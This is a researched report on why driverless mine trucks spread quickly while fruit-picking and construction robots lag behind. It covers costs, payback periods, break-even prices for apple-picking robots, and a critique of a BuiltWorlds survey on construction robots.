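Malykhanov and Vosloo (2024), in *Simulating the Economics of Autonomous Haulage for Mining Trucks*, tested this on a model of a North American open-pit mine. They ran 924 simulations with different numbers of trucks and diggers, including the queues and congestion that many small trucks cause, and calculated the mine's net present value (its future profits discounted to today). Compared with 100-ton trucks with drivers, 40-ton trucks with drivers lowered the value by 9%, automated 100-ton trucks raised it by 23%, and automated 40-ton trucks raised it by 31%. Removing the drivers thus raised the small-truck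 mine's value by about 44%, nearly twice the gain for the large-truck mine. Pronto, which sells driverless systems, asked for the analysis, and it covers only one imaginary mine. The mechanism is sound, but removing drivers would save less in China, where wages are lower than in North America.

The way suppliers sell the system probably mattered as much. EACON at first provided many of the trucks itself, so a mine could try them without buying a fleet. Now customers own most of the trucks it automates, about 2,500 out of 3,100. Its control equipment fits more than 100 models from 16 manufacturers. Retrofitting lets a mine automate without waiting for its existing trucks to wear out, and EACON has done this with used Komatsu trucks in Western Australia. According to EACON Mining Technology's *EACON Completes First Fully Autonomous Haulage Test Cycle in Australia* (2026), the first of these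 had already run for about 20,000 hours, or roughly four years of normal work.

Chinese systems also work alongside human drivers. CiDi, another supplier, says in a stock exchange filing quoted by International Mining that converting a whole mine quickly is costly and often impractical. Mixed fleets let a mine convert its trucks in stages.

Government policy pushed in the same direction. In 2020 eight government departments issued guidelines for "intelligent" coal mines, and later guidance called for unmanned machines to take over at least 30% of dangerous and heavy jobs in coal mines by 2026. Regulators can shut down a mine over safety, which gives mines a reason to keep fewer people on site. In the second half of 2025, Inner Mongolia suspended 15 mines amid a wave of inspections. Revised national safety regulations further encourage automation, but they took effect in February 2026, too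 late to explain the growth up to 2025.

Investors have paid for some of this expansion. EACON lost 189 million yuan in the first half of 2026 on revenue of 549 million. It spent 156 million on research, so it would have lost money even without that spending. Its gross margin was only 1.7% in the first half of 2025, so it was charging roughly what the service cost to deliver. The margin has since risen to 18.9%, and the business may become profitable, but the early growth doesn't prove that mines would have paid a price that covered EACON's full costs.

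China also benefited from starting late. By 2020, mines in Australia and Chile had been using driverless trucks for more than a decade. Yimin still took five years to go from testing retrofitted diesel trucks in April 2020 to running a fleet of 100 cabless electric trucks in May 2025. Once the system worked, it spread quickly from mine to mine. These causes reinforced one another, and nobody seems to have measured how much each contributed.

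### What one fleet costs and saves

Operators rarely publish full accounts for a driverless fleet, so a worked example has to combine several sources. Pitts, writing in the trade magazine Skillings, imagines a copper mine that moves 90 million tonnes of rock a year with 40 ultra-class trucks. Going driverless requires an extra $2.5 million per truck, including the network and site works, or $100 million in total. Langford, in the same magazine, estimates that retrofitting a 240-tonne truck costs $0.8 million to $1.5 million. On these trade-press estimates, converting the 40 trucks would cost $32 million to $60 million, leaving $40 million to $68 million for the network, control room and other site works.

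Skillings assumes savings of 50 cents a tonne, or $45 million a year, which would pay back the investment in 2.2 years before financing, tax, ramp-up losses and later upgrades. The magazine rightly calls this a sensitivity case, not a forecast. It looks optimistic next to the best-known figure from an operator. Rio Tinto reported that in 2017 loading and hauling cost about 15% less per tonne with its driverless trucks than with its conventional ones. A 15% saving is worth 50 cents only if loading and hauling cost $3.33 a tonne with conventional trucks. The right-hand column below assumes they cost $2 a tonne and that the mine gets half the saving in the first year.

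| | Skillings' case | With a 15% saving and a slow first year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | $100 million | $100 million |
| Saving per tonne | $0.50 | $0.30 |
| Saving in the first year | $45 million | $13.5 million |
| Saving in later years | $45 million | $27 million |
| Payback | 2.2 years | 4.2 years |

The second result falls within the three to six years that Langford gives for places with expensive labour. Rio Tinto's 15% figure comes from its own press release, and the company may have automated the mines that suited the trucks best.

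Most of the gain comes from longer running hours and lower wage costs. A driverless truck doesn't stop for breaks or shift changes. Rio Tinto's ran about 700 hours a year longer than its conventional trucks, or roughly 13% more on a typical schedule of 5,000 to 6,000 hours. Price and colleagues also cite a former Rio Tinto chief executive's figure of 13% lower fuel use, and suggest that mines could budget for 7,500 hours from a tyre instead of 5,000. But the mine also pays for software licences, network upkeep and more road maintenance. The extra hours are worth little if the processing plant is already full, unless the mine can manage with fewer trucks.

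The wage saving depends heavily on where the mine is. Caterpillar says a conventional truck needs about 4.5 people and a driverless one fewer than 0.8. For 40 trucks, that is about 148 fewer jobs, which saves $22 million a year if each worker costs the mine $150,000 a year, but only $4.4 million at $30,000. This is why Langford's payback estimate rises to 7 to 12 years where labour is cheap.

Chinese results fit this pattern. China Energy News reports that driverless trucks reached 98% of human efficiency at one coal mine and 107% at another, and the Economic Daily found that a fleet of 260 performed about as well as human drivers. The companies behind the Yimin trucks claim 120%. Xataka On's *Data Replacing Humans* cites the coal association's estimate that operating costs fell by about 8% in mines that adopted the systems. That saving is modest, so safety and government pressure were probably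 important in the decision to buy.

### Why small and short-lived mines gain less

Some costs hardly depend on the number of trucks. A mine with eight trucks needs a control room, trained staff and radio coverage, much like a mine with 40, but has fewer trucks to spread those costs over. China Energy News cites weak investment and long payback periods as obstacles for small and medium-sized mines.

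The time left before a mine closes matters too. In the cautious version of the example above, a mine with four years left would save $94.5 million and never recover its $100 million. With ten years left, it would save $256.5 million. The slow first year hurts the short-lived mine most because it takes up a quarter of its remaining time. A company with several mines could recover some of the money by moving the trucks to another site, but not what it spent on widening roads and digging out waste rock to make room for them.

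Cheaper systems are reducing this disadvantage. A limestone quarry in Shanxi runs eight driverless electric trucks, and its owner has spent more than 60 million yuan (about $8.6 million) on automation and digital systems since 2020. Even if all of that spending is attributed to the trucks, it comes to about $1.1 million per truck, less than half the $2.5 million in Pitts's example. The trucks are presumably much smaller, so the cost per tonne carried may not be lower. Heidelberg Materials, a producer of cement and aggregates, plans to put Pronto's system on more than 100 trucks across its sites worldwide. Buying for many quarries lets it spread some costs that a single small site could not justify.

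### Work that still needs people

Before a truck can haul rock, someone has to drill holes, fill them with explosive, blast the rock loose and load it. Drilling is partly automated, and Rio Tinto coordinates driverless drills as well as trucks and trains from a centre near Perth, more than 1,500 kilometres from the mines. Loading is harder to automate because each scoop changes the shape of the pile, and Price and colleagues note that a driverless digger must fill the truck to the right weight without slipping off the ledge it stands on. CiDi has equipped partially automated diggers in Australia.

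Charging blast holes requires precise handling of a truckload of explosives, so even rare mistakes are unacceptable. CiDi told Reuters in July 2026 that it expected to have explosive-handling machines ready in the third quarter and drilling robots early in 2027. Maintenance has changed less. A haul truck repeats one route thousands of times, whereas a mechanic faces a different fault each time, often in a cramped space with worn or seized parts.

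Underground mines can't use satellite positioning, and their tunnels are narrow and hard to cover with radio. Li Binghao, who leads a mining technology laboratory at the University of New South Wales, told Evans that these mines are likely to remain semi-autonomous for the foreseeable future.

Haulage itself isn't fully automated either. Metal mines often have to blend ore from different parts of the pit to keep its quality steady, which makes dispatching harder than in a coal mine. EACON served only five metal mines in China in June 2026, although one of them, a copper mine in Tibet more than 5,000 metres above sea level, had 60 driverless trucks. Mixing driverless and human-driven vehicles reduces the advantage of a closed site, because human drivers are less predictable than driverless trucks. Weather and road damage cause trouble even in large, modern fleets. According to the Economic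 Daily, the systems still have limited ability to recognise hazards and respond to emergencies in extreme weather or where the road surface has broken up.

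## Why do tractors steer themselves while fruit is still picked by hand?

A mine owner can widen the roads and keep strangers off the site. Farmers have less control over the conditions their machines work in, because crops grow unevenly, ripen at different times and are exposed to the weather. Even so, machines now do some farm jobs almost everywhere and others almost nowhere, depending mostly on how much the machine has to touch and how easily it can damage what it touches.

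### Steering over open ground

Like a driverless mine truck, a tractor can cross a grain field by following a planned line using satellite positioning. It doesn't have to handle individual plants, and a small steering error only makes one pass overlap the last. In Daily's *Is the crop robotics market maturing?* (2026), Michael Rose, who contributes to a survey of crop-robot companies by the consulting firm The Mixing Bowl, calls navigation on tractors and combine harvesters "fully deployed, fully commercialized".

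Driverless tractors are much rarer. When the Dutch company AgXeed raised €20 million in December 2026, it had more than 100 machines, most of them in commercial use (Morrison, *AgXeed raises €20m to prove autonomous farming can pay its way*, 2026). Together they have worked over 120,000 hours, or roughly 1,200 hours each. A driverless mine truck runs that long in less than three months. Part of the reason is that field work is seasonal, so an expensive machine stands idle much of the year. Tractor drivers also do jobs besides steering, such as clearing a blocked seed drill, and rules in some places require a person nearby.

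Orchard rows suit driverless vehicles too. *Washington's next apple pickers could be robots with vacuum-powered fingers* (Clarridge, 2026) reports that Bonsai Robotics makes systems that steer sprayers between the trees with nobody on board.

### Milking and weeding

Robots have milked cows on commercial farms since 1992, even though milking requires contact with a live animal. The cow walks into a stall, usually to get feed, and a reader identifies her from a tag. A robotic arm then finds her teats with a laser or camera, cleans them and attaches the cups. The machine stays in one place under a roof, and the same few dozen cows return to it several times a day. It also works all year, so a farm can recover its price much more easily than that of a machine used only at harvest time. Milking robots are now a mature product and are common in northern Europe.

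Weeding robots are newer, but they have a big advantage over fruit-picking robots because they are meant to destroy their targets. Carbon Robotics sells a machine that finds weeds with cameras and burns them with lasers, so it doesn't have to grip anything. A missed weed does little harm if a later pass can kill it. TerraClear instead maps individual weeds across whole fields (Cook, 2026, *Seattle's AI weed wars*).

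These machines are on sale, but the business is fragile. Precision Farming Dealer cited a forecast that weeding robots would reach commercial scale in the United States and Europe by the end of 2026. In October, Carbon Robotics cut jobs across several departments but did not say how many (Schlosser, 2026, *Seattle ag-tech startup Carbon Robotics reduces workforce, citing economic conditions*). That same month, Aigen, which makes solar-powered weeding robots, was taking on new crops and customers, helped by expensive diesel (Schlosser, 2026, *Data farmers*).

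### Who sells a picking robot?

A greenhouse should be the easiest place to pick fruit by machine, since it has regular rows and no wind or rain. University of Georgia's *Thinking before picking* describes a tomato robot from Osaka Metropolitan University that estimates how easy each tomato will be to pick and chooses the best angle of approach. The robot succeeded 81% of the time, often by trying from the side after a frontal attempt failed. In Canada, where greenhouse growers have invested heavily in other automation, people still do most of the harvesting.

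Controlled conditions also cost money. 80 Acres Farms, which grew crops indoors, shut down in August 2026 after a sale fell through (Millikan, 2026, *Indoor farming company shutters, more than 50 laid off at Marysville site*). Because the company didn't make robots, its failure is better evidence about the economics of indoor farming than about picking robots.

Outdoors, picking robots have hardly reached the market. Engineers showed in 1985 that a camera-guided robot arm could pick fruit from a tree. Forty years later, Stavros Vougioukas and colleagues wrote in the farm economics magazine Choices that no tree-fruit grower had adopted such a robot commercially. In October 2026, AgriDynamics Robotics was showing a prototype apple harvester in Washington State, and Clarridge reports that it will undergo more orchard tests at a site due to open in spring 2027.

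Good test results have not been enough to keep a company in business. *Economic viability of robotic fruit harvesters to reduce large seasonal labor demands* (Charlton, Devadoss and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 report in which the start-up Abundant Robotics claimed to pick 91% of apples at one second each. The company closed in 2021. The Mixing Bowl's survey, which covers every kind of crop robot, listed 400 companies in 2026, a quarter more than in 2024. According to Daily, 20% of the companies listed in 2024 had left the market by 2026, and 36% of those on the new list were newcomers. That is about 64 departures and 144 arrivals. Investors haven't given up on crop robots, but few of these companies have had long to prove themselves.

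John Deere's latest orchard purchase, in November 2026, was Orchard AI, a company that provides tractor-mounted cameras rather than picking arms (Daily, 2026, *John Deere continues agtech acquisition streak, purchases Orchard AI*).

### How a picking robot works

A picking robot has to find the fruit, reach it, detach it and carry it to a bin. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed apple robot built by Michigan State University and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), and its trials in two commercial orchards in Washington. A tractor pulls the robot on a trailer, and an operator stops at each tree and adjusts the robot's position.

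A fixed camera records colour and distance. One neural network, prompted with the word "apple", draws a box around each fruit, and another traces its outline. The software then calculates each fruit's position in 3D. On test images, the detector found 81% of the apples that people had marked, and 97% of its detections were correct. The estimated positions were off by about 1 mm on average for apples in plain view and 9 mm for partly hidden ones. Because a moving arm blurs the picture, the software waits for an arm to leave the view before it chooses that arm's next target.

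Each arm is a hollow tube that ends in a soft silicone suction cup. The arm moves quickly to a point 10 cm in front of the apple, then takes a second to cover the remaining distance with the suction on. The slow approach gives the cup time to form a seal and avoids knocking the apple off its branch. The cup can be up to 1.5 cm off centre and still grip.

The cup then turns 180 degrees to break the stem. Twisting takes less force than pulling and shakes the neighbouring apples less. The arm swings aside and drops the apple onto a foam-lined ramp. Conveyors carry it to a bin, where another device spreads the fruit evenly so apples don't fall far or hit each other.

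The robot picked the apple in 80% of 1,738 attempts over four days in October 2025. Each arm took 7.53 seconds per attempt, so if both arms worked constantly, the robot would pick an apple about every 4.7 seconds. The farm budget that Charlton and colleagues use implies that a human picker takes about 2.6 seconds per apple. The robot is therefore roughly half as fast as one person, even before counting the time it takes to move between trees.

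Other prototypes pick at similar speeds. A Chinese robot averages 7.5 seconds per apple, according to People's Daily Online's Japanese edition (人民網日本語版, 2026). The founder of the company opening the Washington test site told Clarridge that each AgriDynamics arm picks an apple in three to four seconds. If so, a machine with several such arms would pick faster than a person.

The Michigan State group's robots have improved, but slowly by the standards of software. The group's single-armed robot of 2022 succeeded 52% of the time. Li (2025), in *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot*, reported about 80% for the previous two-armed version. The latest figure is also 80%, but on a stricter measure that counts every failed attempt. The earlier measure ignored failures if the robot got the apple on a later try. Each arm also became 9% faster from one version to the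 next.

Fruit-picking robots have shown little clear improvement in speed or in the share of fruit they pick. According to Choices, a 2014 review found robots that picked 50 to 84% of the fruit, taking 3 to 14.3 seconds per fruit. Today's prototypes are still within those ranges, although researchers may now be testing them in harder conditions. One obstacle is that an orchard has only one harvest a year, so a team that finds a fault in October may have to wait until the next autumn to test the repair on the same trees.

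### Hidden fruit, bruises and speed

Picking nearly all of the fruit is difficult partly because errors compound across steps. Choices gives the example of a robot that succeeds 95% of the time at each of five steps and so picks only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the fruit. To pick 95%, it would have to succeed about 99% of the time at every step.

Vougioukas, an engineer at the University of California, Davis, thinks leaves are the greatest obstacle. A robot can't pick fruit that leaves hide from its cameras. In UC Davis' *Stavros Vougioukas on the Future of Farm Robotics*, he explains that human pickers very quickly look from several angles and feel around with their hands, and "don't miss anything". Researchers have tried moving the camera, adding more cameras and blowing the leaves aside. More cameras need more computing power, and tests of blowing leaves aside have been inconclusive.

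Even when a robot can see part of a fruit, leaves slow it down. *HarvestPoint-ACT* (2026) tested a robot arm on fruit held in place by magnets. When leaves covered less than a quarter of the fruit, the arm succeeded 88.5% of the time and took 12 to 13 seconds. When they covered more than three-quarters, it succeeded 76% of the time and took 23 to 29 seconds. A robot can save a lot of time by skipping hidden fruit, but then someone else has to pick it. The single-armed apple robots that Charlton and colleagues list show a similar pattern. One took about four seconds per apple but picked only 47% of the fruit, while two others picked over 80% but took 6 and 12.5 seconds. The apple robots were tested in different orchards, so the trees may explain some of the difference.

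Picking faster can also bruise fruit, because the arm hits it harder and a hurried grip can slip. The Michigan State results don't clearly show this. After a month in cold storage, 2.4% of the apples picked at nearly full speed had bruises, compared with 4.9% of those picked at a slower setting and 1.3% of those picked by hand. Each robot group had fewer than 200 apples, so the difference between the two speeds is only about four apples.

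Other kinds of damage were more common. A third of the robot-picked apples had lost their stems, and between 12% and 19% had punctured skin, compared with 6.5% of those picked by hand. In a separate test, 85% of robot-picked Pink Lady apples made the top USDA grade, compared with almost 99% of hand-picked ones sent through the same conveyors. EverCrisp apples showed no such loss.

Soft fruit is even harder to pick by machine. *CLASP* (2026) describes a robot that harvests blueberries in clusters and succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts. But it harvested at only 58% of the speed of hand picking, even when a person lined up its gripper with each cluster.

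Adding arms can make up for their slow speed, but it also makes the machine more expensive. Vougioukas points out that a robot costing a quarter of a million dollars can't compete if it picks only as fast as one or two people.

### What could a grower afford to pay?

Nobody yet sells an apple-picking robot at a known price. Charlton and colleagues therefore used a 2019 budget for Gala apples in Washington to work out the break-even price, the most a grower could pay for a robot and still earn the same profit as with hand labour. Their robot has nine arms, each picking an apple in five seconds. It picks 60% of the fruit, and workers pick the rest. Of the hand-picked apples, 80% are good enough for the fresh market, compared with 75% of the robot-picked ones. One operator, paid 40% more than a picker, looks after two robots.

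An acre produces 80 bins of about 2,100 apples each, and the robot picks 48 of those bins. Five points of extra damage means that 2.4 bins sell for processing at $64.75 instead of to the fresh market at $481. The grower therefore loses

2.4 × ($481 − $64.75) = $999 per acre

In return, the robot saves labour. Picking an acre by hand takes 120 hours. The robot picks its share in about 16 hours, and workers need 48 hours to pick the rest. The table gives the full comparison for one acre over one year.

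| | Hand picking | With the robot | Effect on profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | $31,820 | $30,821 | −$999 |
| Picking labour | $2,255 | $1,107 | +$1,148 |
| Packing | $18,360 | $17,972 | +$388 |
| Robot fuel and upkeep | None | $405 | −$405 |
| Overhead and interest saved | | | +$116 |
| Profit before buying the robot | −$10,721 | −$10,473 | +$248 |

Packing costs fall because fewer apples go to the fresh market. The overhead line is there because Charlton and colleagues add about 10% to all running costs, so every dollar saved is worth slightly more. Growing Gala apples loses money either way in this budget, largely because it counts nearly $10,000 an acre in fixed costs, including the income the grower could have earned from the land and capital elsewhere. (The paper's own table misprints the hand-picking loss, but the text has it right.)

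To turn a yearly gain into a price, Charlton and colleagues treat the robot as a ten-year loan:

price = acres × (yearly gain per acre / 12) × (1 − (1 + r)^(−120)) / r

Here r is the monthly interest rate, 5% divided by 12, and 120 is the number of months. The last part of the formula comes to 94.28. A robot that covers 40.5 acres a year is therefore worth 40.5 × ($248.42 / 12) × 94.28, or about $79,046. That is less than a third of the $250,000 price of the machine in Vougioukas's example.

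The price is so low because picking labour is only about 7% of the value of the crop. Even a free robot that replaced all of that labour would save less than $2,500 an acre, while the apples sell for more than $30,000, so a small loss of quality can cancel the saving. Mines don't have this problem, because rough handling by a driverless truck doesn't make the rock less valuable.

### How sensitive is the break-even price?

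The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Break-even price for 40.5 acres |
| --- | --- |
| None | $79,046 |
| Wages 25% higher | $179,734 |
| 3 seconds per apple per arm | $155,281 |
| 6 seconds per apple per arm | $40,928 |
| Robot picks 80% of the fruit | $113,190 |
| 1 point of extra damage | $224,317 |
| 7.5 points of extra damage | −$11,749 |
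| One operator per robot | $7,190 |
| One operator per three robots | $103,002 |
| Robot lasts 15 years | $106,020 |

A negative price means someone would have to pay the grower to use the robot. Damage has the largest effect. Each extra point of damage takes about $36,000 off the price, so the robot becomes worthless at a little over 7 points. Picking 80% of the fruit instead of 60% adds only about $34,000, because workers can still sell what the robot misses. In this model, leaving an apple on the tree is better than spoiling it, and a slow, rough robot is worth less if it picks more of the crop.

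In *USDA's next-gen apple robot targets 80 percent picking rate*, Renfu Lu, who leads the USDA side of the Michigan State project, gives an 80% picking rate as the goal. On Charlton and colleagues' figures, however, a Gala grower would gain slightly more from cutting the extra damage from 5 percentage points to 4 than from raising the picking rate from 60% to 80%.

The number of robots one operator can look after is almost as important. A robot loses nearly all of its value if it needs its own operator. The Michigan State robot currently needs one person for two arms.

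The model also gives a rough value for the Michigan State design. Suppose a nine-armed version picked 60% of the fruit at the 7.53 seconds per arm that Zhu and colleagues measured. Linear extrapolation from the table gives about $128,000 with 1 point of extra damage and about −$17,000 with 5 points. Both damage levels are plausible given the evidence. Under 1% of the robot-picked apples fell below the top two grades straight after harvest, but after a month in storage, even the better of the two robot groups had a puncture rate 5 points higher than the hand-picked apples. Whether this design could pay depends on how many of those punctured apples a packing house would reject.

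Expensive varieties make robots less attractive. Honeycrisp apples sell for more than Gala but bruise more easily, so using the robot to pick them lowers profit by $353 an acre. The robot's break-even price is about −$112,000, which means a grower would lose money even if it were free. A much gentler robot, with only 1.7 percentage points of extra damage, would be worth $150,000.

### What the model leaves out

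Charlton and colleagues assume that the workers who follow the robot pick as fast as before, at 1.5 hours per bin. This is doubtful, because the robot will have taken the apples that were easiest to see and reach. Picking the remaining fruit costs about $994 an acre with overhead. If that picking took 25% longer, it would erase the $248 gain. Vougioukas, one of the paper's co-authors, told UC Davis that workers would be less productive in such an orchard and would need to be paid differently.

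In the model, the robot also works ten hours a day for 90 days. Gala apples ripen over a few weeks, so the grower would need other varieties to fill the season, and the Honeycrisp result shows that some of those could lose money. If the robot covered half as many acres, the break-even price would fall to about $28,000.

It is also generous to assume that nine arms will work at full speed. Arms that share a tree can get in each other's way, and a machine slows down when one part of the tree has less fruit than another. The model also leaves out the cost of preparing the orchard and assumes a robot can select apples by colour without slowing down. Lu says the USDA robot can't yet select by ripeness.

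The base case probably understates what labour now costs, and so undervalues the robot. It uses a wage of $18.79 an hour including overhead. By 2024, the legal minimum for foreign guest workers in Washington had reached $19.25, or about $24 with overhead, which is above the 25% rise in the table. The higher break-even price isn't necessarily right either, because apple prices and other costs will also have changed. A grower could afford a $150,000 robot at a wage of about $22 an hour, and a $250,000 robot at about $27.

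The model also assumes that workers are available. A grower who can't find enough workers may lose part of the crop, and a robot that prevented this would be worth much more than its savings on wages. But Charlton and colleagues expect many growers to put off buying an early robot if it is unreliable, because a later one is likely to be much better.

### Orchards planted for robots

Growers can make picking easier by changing the trees, much as a mine can widen its roads. In a traditional orchard, trees stand 20 feet or more apart and can grow over 16 feet tall, with branches in every direction and much of the fruit deep inside. To make a "fruiting wall", growers plant dwarf trees close together and train the branches along wires. Choices describes walls that are often less than 2 feet deep and generally under 12 feet tall, so most of the fruit is near the surface.

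The way trees are grown seems to have a large effect on how well robots pick. The company Advanced Farm reported that its six-armed prototype picked 40% to 90% of the apples on trees trained along wires, and did best where the trees were most uniform. The USDA robot picked 60% to 80% in Michigan orchards, where trees are often less regular. In Washington, the USDA robot did about equally well on a fruiting wall and on "tall spindle" trees, a narrow shape that is also common in densely planted orchards. So a grower may not need a perfect wall, as long as the trees are narrow and fairly even.

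Many growers have already planted fruiting walls because the walls raise yields and help people pick faster. But the shape that yields the most fruit isn't always the easiest for a robot to pick. Fuji apple trees trained into a V produce about 20% more fruit than upright ones, and some growers report gains of up to 30%. The V also puts some of the fruit on the back of the leaning branches, though, where a robot has trouble reaching it. For a crop worth over $30,000 an acre, a 20% higher yield is worth far more than the $248 a year that a robot would add.

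Replanting is slow because apple trees can stay productive for decades, and new ones take several years to bear a full crop. If orchards last 25 years and growers replant an equal share each year, only 4% of the land changes annually, and converting half takes more than 12 years. Growers are unlikely to replant sooner just for the robot, because in the base case it is worth $1,952 an acre over its whole life, too little to justify pulling up healthy trees.

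Growers also have to choose a tree shape long before they know which robots will be on sale, and robot makers have to design for the orchards that exist now. The head of Washington's tree fruit research commission told Clarridge that growers there won't buy a robot until it has been through a local season. A robot that passes its tests in 2027 will therefore mostly have to work among trees planted years earlier for human pickers.

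## Why have robots changed building sites so little?

A building site changes every day, and a floor that is bare on Monday may be full of pallets by Wednesday. When the builders finish, the site is gone, and the next job has a different plan, ground and materials. An orchard, by contrast, has the same rows every autumn for decades once a grower has trained the trees to suit a machine.

Construction work also passes between many firms. *What bricklaying has taught Monumental about robots in construction* (Wessling, 2026) reports that a dozen subcontractors may share one site, and that a robot crew can arrive to find that nobody has delivered the bricks. Monumental, a Dutch bricklaying company, once learned a few weeks before a job that the bricks would be pitch black. Its vision software had been trained on red and lighter bricks and could not recognise black ones, so the engineers had to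 retrain it.

Every task also has a fixed cost, because someone must bring the machine in, set it up and check the result. Suppose a robot lays 300 bricks an hour, a mason lays 60, and the robot takes two hours to set up. The robot finishes first only if the wall has more than

2 / (1/60 − 1/300) = 150 bricks

If three people attend the robot the whole time, it saves labour only on walls of more than 900 bricks, or about 15 square metres. Many stretches of wall between a corner and a window are smaller.

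### Bricklaying

Bricklaying has been hard to mechanize, even though it repeats one movement thousands of times. Potter, who writes about the construction industry, found patents for mechanical bricklayers going back to 1899 (Potter, *Where are the robotic bricklayers*). The main difficulty is mortar, which is neither quite solid nor quite liquid and varies from batch to batch. A mason constantly checks whether each brick is level and taps it into place.

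SAM, a robot arm from the American firm Construction Robotics, has laid bricks with mortar on commercial sites since 2015. The trade magazine ForConstructionPros reports that an upgraded version lays 350 an hour, or about 3,000 a day, two to three times the rate of a pair of masons. But SAM needs a mason to operate it, a labourer to load it and another mason to fix wall ties and clean up. Divided among those three people, its output is 1,000 bricks each per day, against 500 to 750 for each mason working by hand, though the second figure doesn't count the labourer the masons would normally have.

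According to Potter, SAM can't turn corners or finish the joints, and it struggles to beat masons on short walls. Alsever (2019), in *How robots are changing the construction industry*, reports that machines from SAM's maker cost between $75,000 and $500,000 in 2019 and had worked on 165 sites. The company's simpler machine, which lifts heavy blocks while a mason guides them, seems to have sold better.

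Hadrian, from the Australian company FBR, lays blocks with adhesive instead of mortar. A truck-mounted boom carries the blocks to an arm at its tip, which can reach corners and narrow spaces. On its first commercial building, in 2020, Hadrian averaged 174 blocks an hour and peaked at 228, according to The Market Online. FBR's *Appendix 4E & Unaudited Preliminary Financial Report* (2026) reports more than 285 an hour for the newest unit in a factory test. Potter says an American mason lays around 400 blocks a day. If the blocks are comparable, the 2020 machine could lay that many in a little over two hours.

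This speed has brought in little business. Early in 2026, FBR signed a contract to build at least 5,400 square metres of wall in the state of Victoria over two years, at a price of A$400,000 to A$450,000, including blocks and adhesive (FBR, 2026). At its record rate of 36 square metres an hour, the newest unit could lay 5,400 square metres in 150 hours.

FBR has also discussed selling a Hadrian to a builder for A$7.8 million. Even at the top of the contract's price range, the buyer would have to build 93,600 square metres of wall to bring in that much revenue, before paying for blocks or crew. At record speed, this would take about 2,600 hours, little more than a year of normal shifts. It would be harder to find enough walls that were close together and ready on the right day.

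FBR ended June 2026 with A$27,814 in cash and accumulated losses of A$204 million, though it could still raise money by selling shares. It has expanded into welding robots, and its goals for the following year include building walls commercially in Australia.

Monumental uses smaller, cheaper machines. In 2024 the components of one robot cost $25,000, according to Fortune (2024). One robot lays bricks while two others fetch bricks and mortar. Contractors pay by the brick or the square metre, and in 2024 they paid about what a human bricklayer would have charged. A mason still smoothed the joints and fixed the wall ties.

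The robots have since learned to build corners, but masons still fit the lintels over openings (Mereu, 2026, *How Monumental taught robots to think like masons*). By August 2026 Monumental had over 150 robots and had worked on more than 100 homes. Nearly half of those homes came in the three months to July, according to *The Bricklaying Robot That Raised $32M and Built 100 Houses*, in the newsletter Bricks & Bytes. That is rapid growth, but 150 robots make 50 crews of three, so each crew averaged only about one home in those three months. Some robots were probably new or working on other kinds of building, but many must have spent a lot of time idle.

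### Printing the floor plan

Before a crew can put up interior walls, someone has to mark the walls' positions on the concrete, traditionally with a tape measure and a chalk line. Dusty Robotics, an American company, makes a 10-kilogram wheeled printer that draws the plan on the floor at full size, accurate to 1.6 millimetres.

The printer needs one operator, who sets up a laser tracker within sight of at least three surveyed reference points. The tracker follows the robot for up to 160 feet indoors. If something blocks the beam, the robot can keep printing for about a second, or 75 centimetres of line. The operator also scans obstacles missing from the plan, sweeps away puddles and changes the battery every two or three hours. The robot can't print in the rain, and other people have to prepare the digital plan beforehand.

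Dusty Robotics' layout robot draws lines at 0.75 metres a second, and *The Construction Robot That Prints Your Model on the Floor* advertises layout up to ten times faster than by hand. The company's robots had printed 91 million square feet by January 2024 (Dusty Robotics (2024)) and have now passed 300 million. Contractors pay for each day they use the robot, plus software access and training, but Dusty Robotics' *Pricing* gives no dollar amounts.

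This is probably the most successful of the three kinds of machine, and it has the easiest job. It handles no materials, people still build everything the lines describe, and a crew can correct a wrong line before anyone builds on it.

### Excavators with empty cabs

In August 2026 the American company Bedrock Robotics announced that its excavators were working with nobody on board, after a year of supervised tests. The sites include a water treatment plant in Nevada and an earthmoving project of several million cubic yards in Texas (Oitzman, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off*).

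A site manager sets the plan, and the excavator clears ground and makes rough cuts, but it does not yet do more delicate digging. If the machine gets stuck, it alerts a person, and Construction Dive reports that it stops when someone comes too close. On another project, Bedrock's excavators loaded more than 65,000 cubic yards of earth and rock into trucks that people drove (ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project*). Without the hours worked, that figure doesn't show whether the machines match a skilled operator.

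Bedrock has not published a price. Built Robotics, an earlier company, charged contractors a monthly fee in 2019, and workers on remote wind farms oversaw several of its bulldozers at once. Bedrock advertises that its equipment can be added to a contractor's own excavators in the same day, but in August it was still deploying only new machines it had fitted out and tested itself.

Large earthworks resemble a mine more than a building. The site is open, the tolerances are loose, and most other trades haven't arrived yet. Excavation may therefore automate quickly, but that would be weak evidence of how soon robots will install pipes.

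### What do the BuiltWorlds surveys measure?

In a much-quoted survey by BuiltWorlds (2026), a Chicago research and events company, the share of contractors using jobsite robots "to some degree" rose from 29% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. But in 2026, 32% had only piloted one.

These figures don't agree with BuiltWorlds' other publications. A year earlier, the company put the 2025 share at 46%, down from 65% in 2024, according to The Robot Report's *Construction robotics finds interest, but adoption wavers, reports BuiltWorlds* (2025). BuiltWorlds' *2026 Annual Equipment & Robotics Benchmarking Report* (2026) describes the latest increase as nearly 45%, but a rise from 29% to 79% is an increase of 172%.

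BuiltWorlds gives no sample size and doesn't explain how it chose respondents. It collected answers through an online form that took about 15 minutes, so firms interested in robots were probably more likely to take part.

Only 31 firms appear to have answered the robot questions. BuiltWorlds' *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026) gives shares of 13%, 16%, 19%, 23%, 32%, 35%, 39% and 45%, which all match whole numbers of firms out of 31 when rounded. The same page says 39% of firms use robots for accuracy, while the company's announcement says 75%. Both figures would fit if 12 firms gave that answer, out of 31 respondents and 16 robot users. The two figures for reducing manual effort, 32% and 63%, would fit ten firms in the same way. The table reconstructs the answers from these inferred counts.

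| Furthest stage reached in 2026 | Share | Firms, if 31 answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard part of operations | 0% | 0 |
| Regular use across projects | 16% | 5 |
| Selective use | 19% | 6 |
| Pilot only | 32% | 10 |
| Exploring or researching | 23% | 7 |
| None of these | 10% | 3 |

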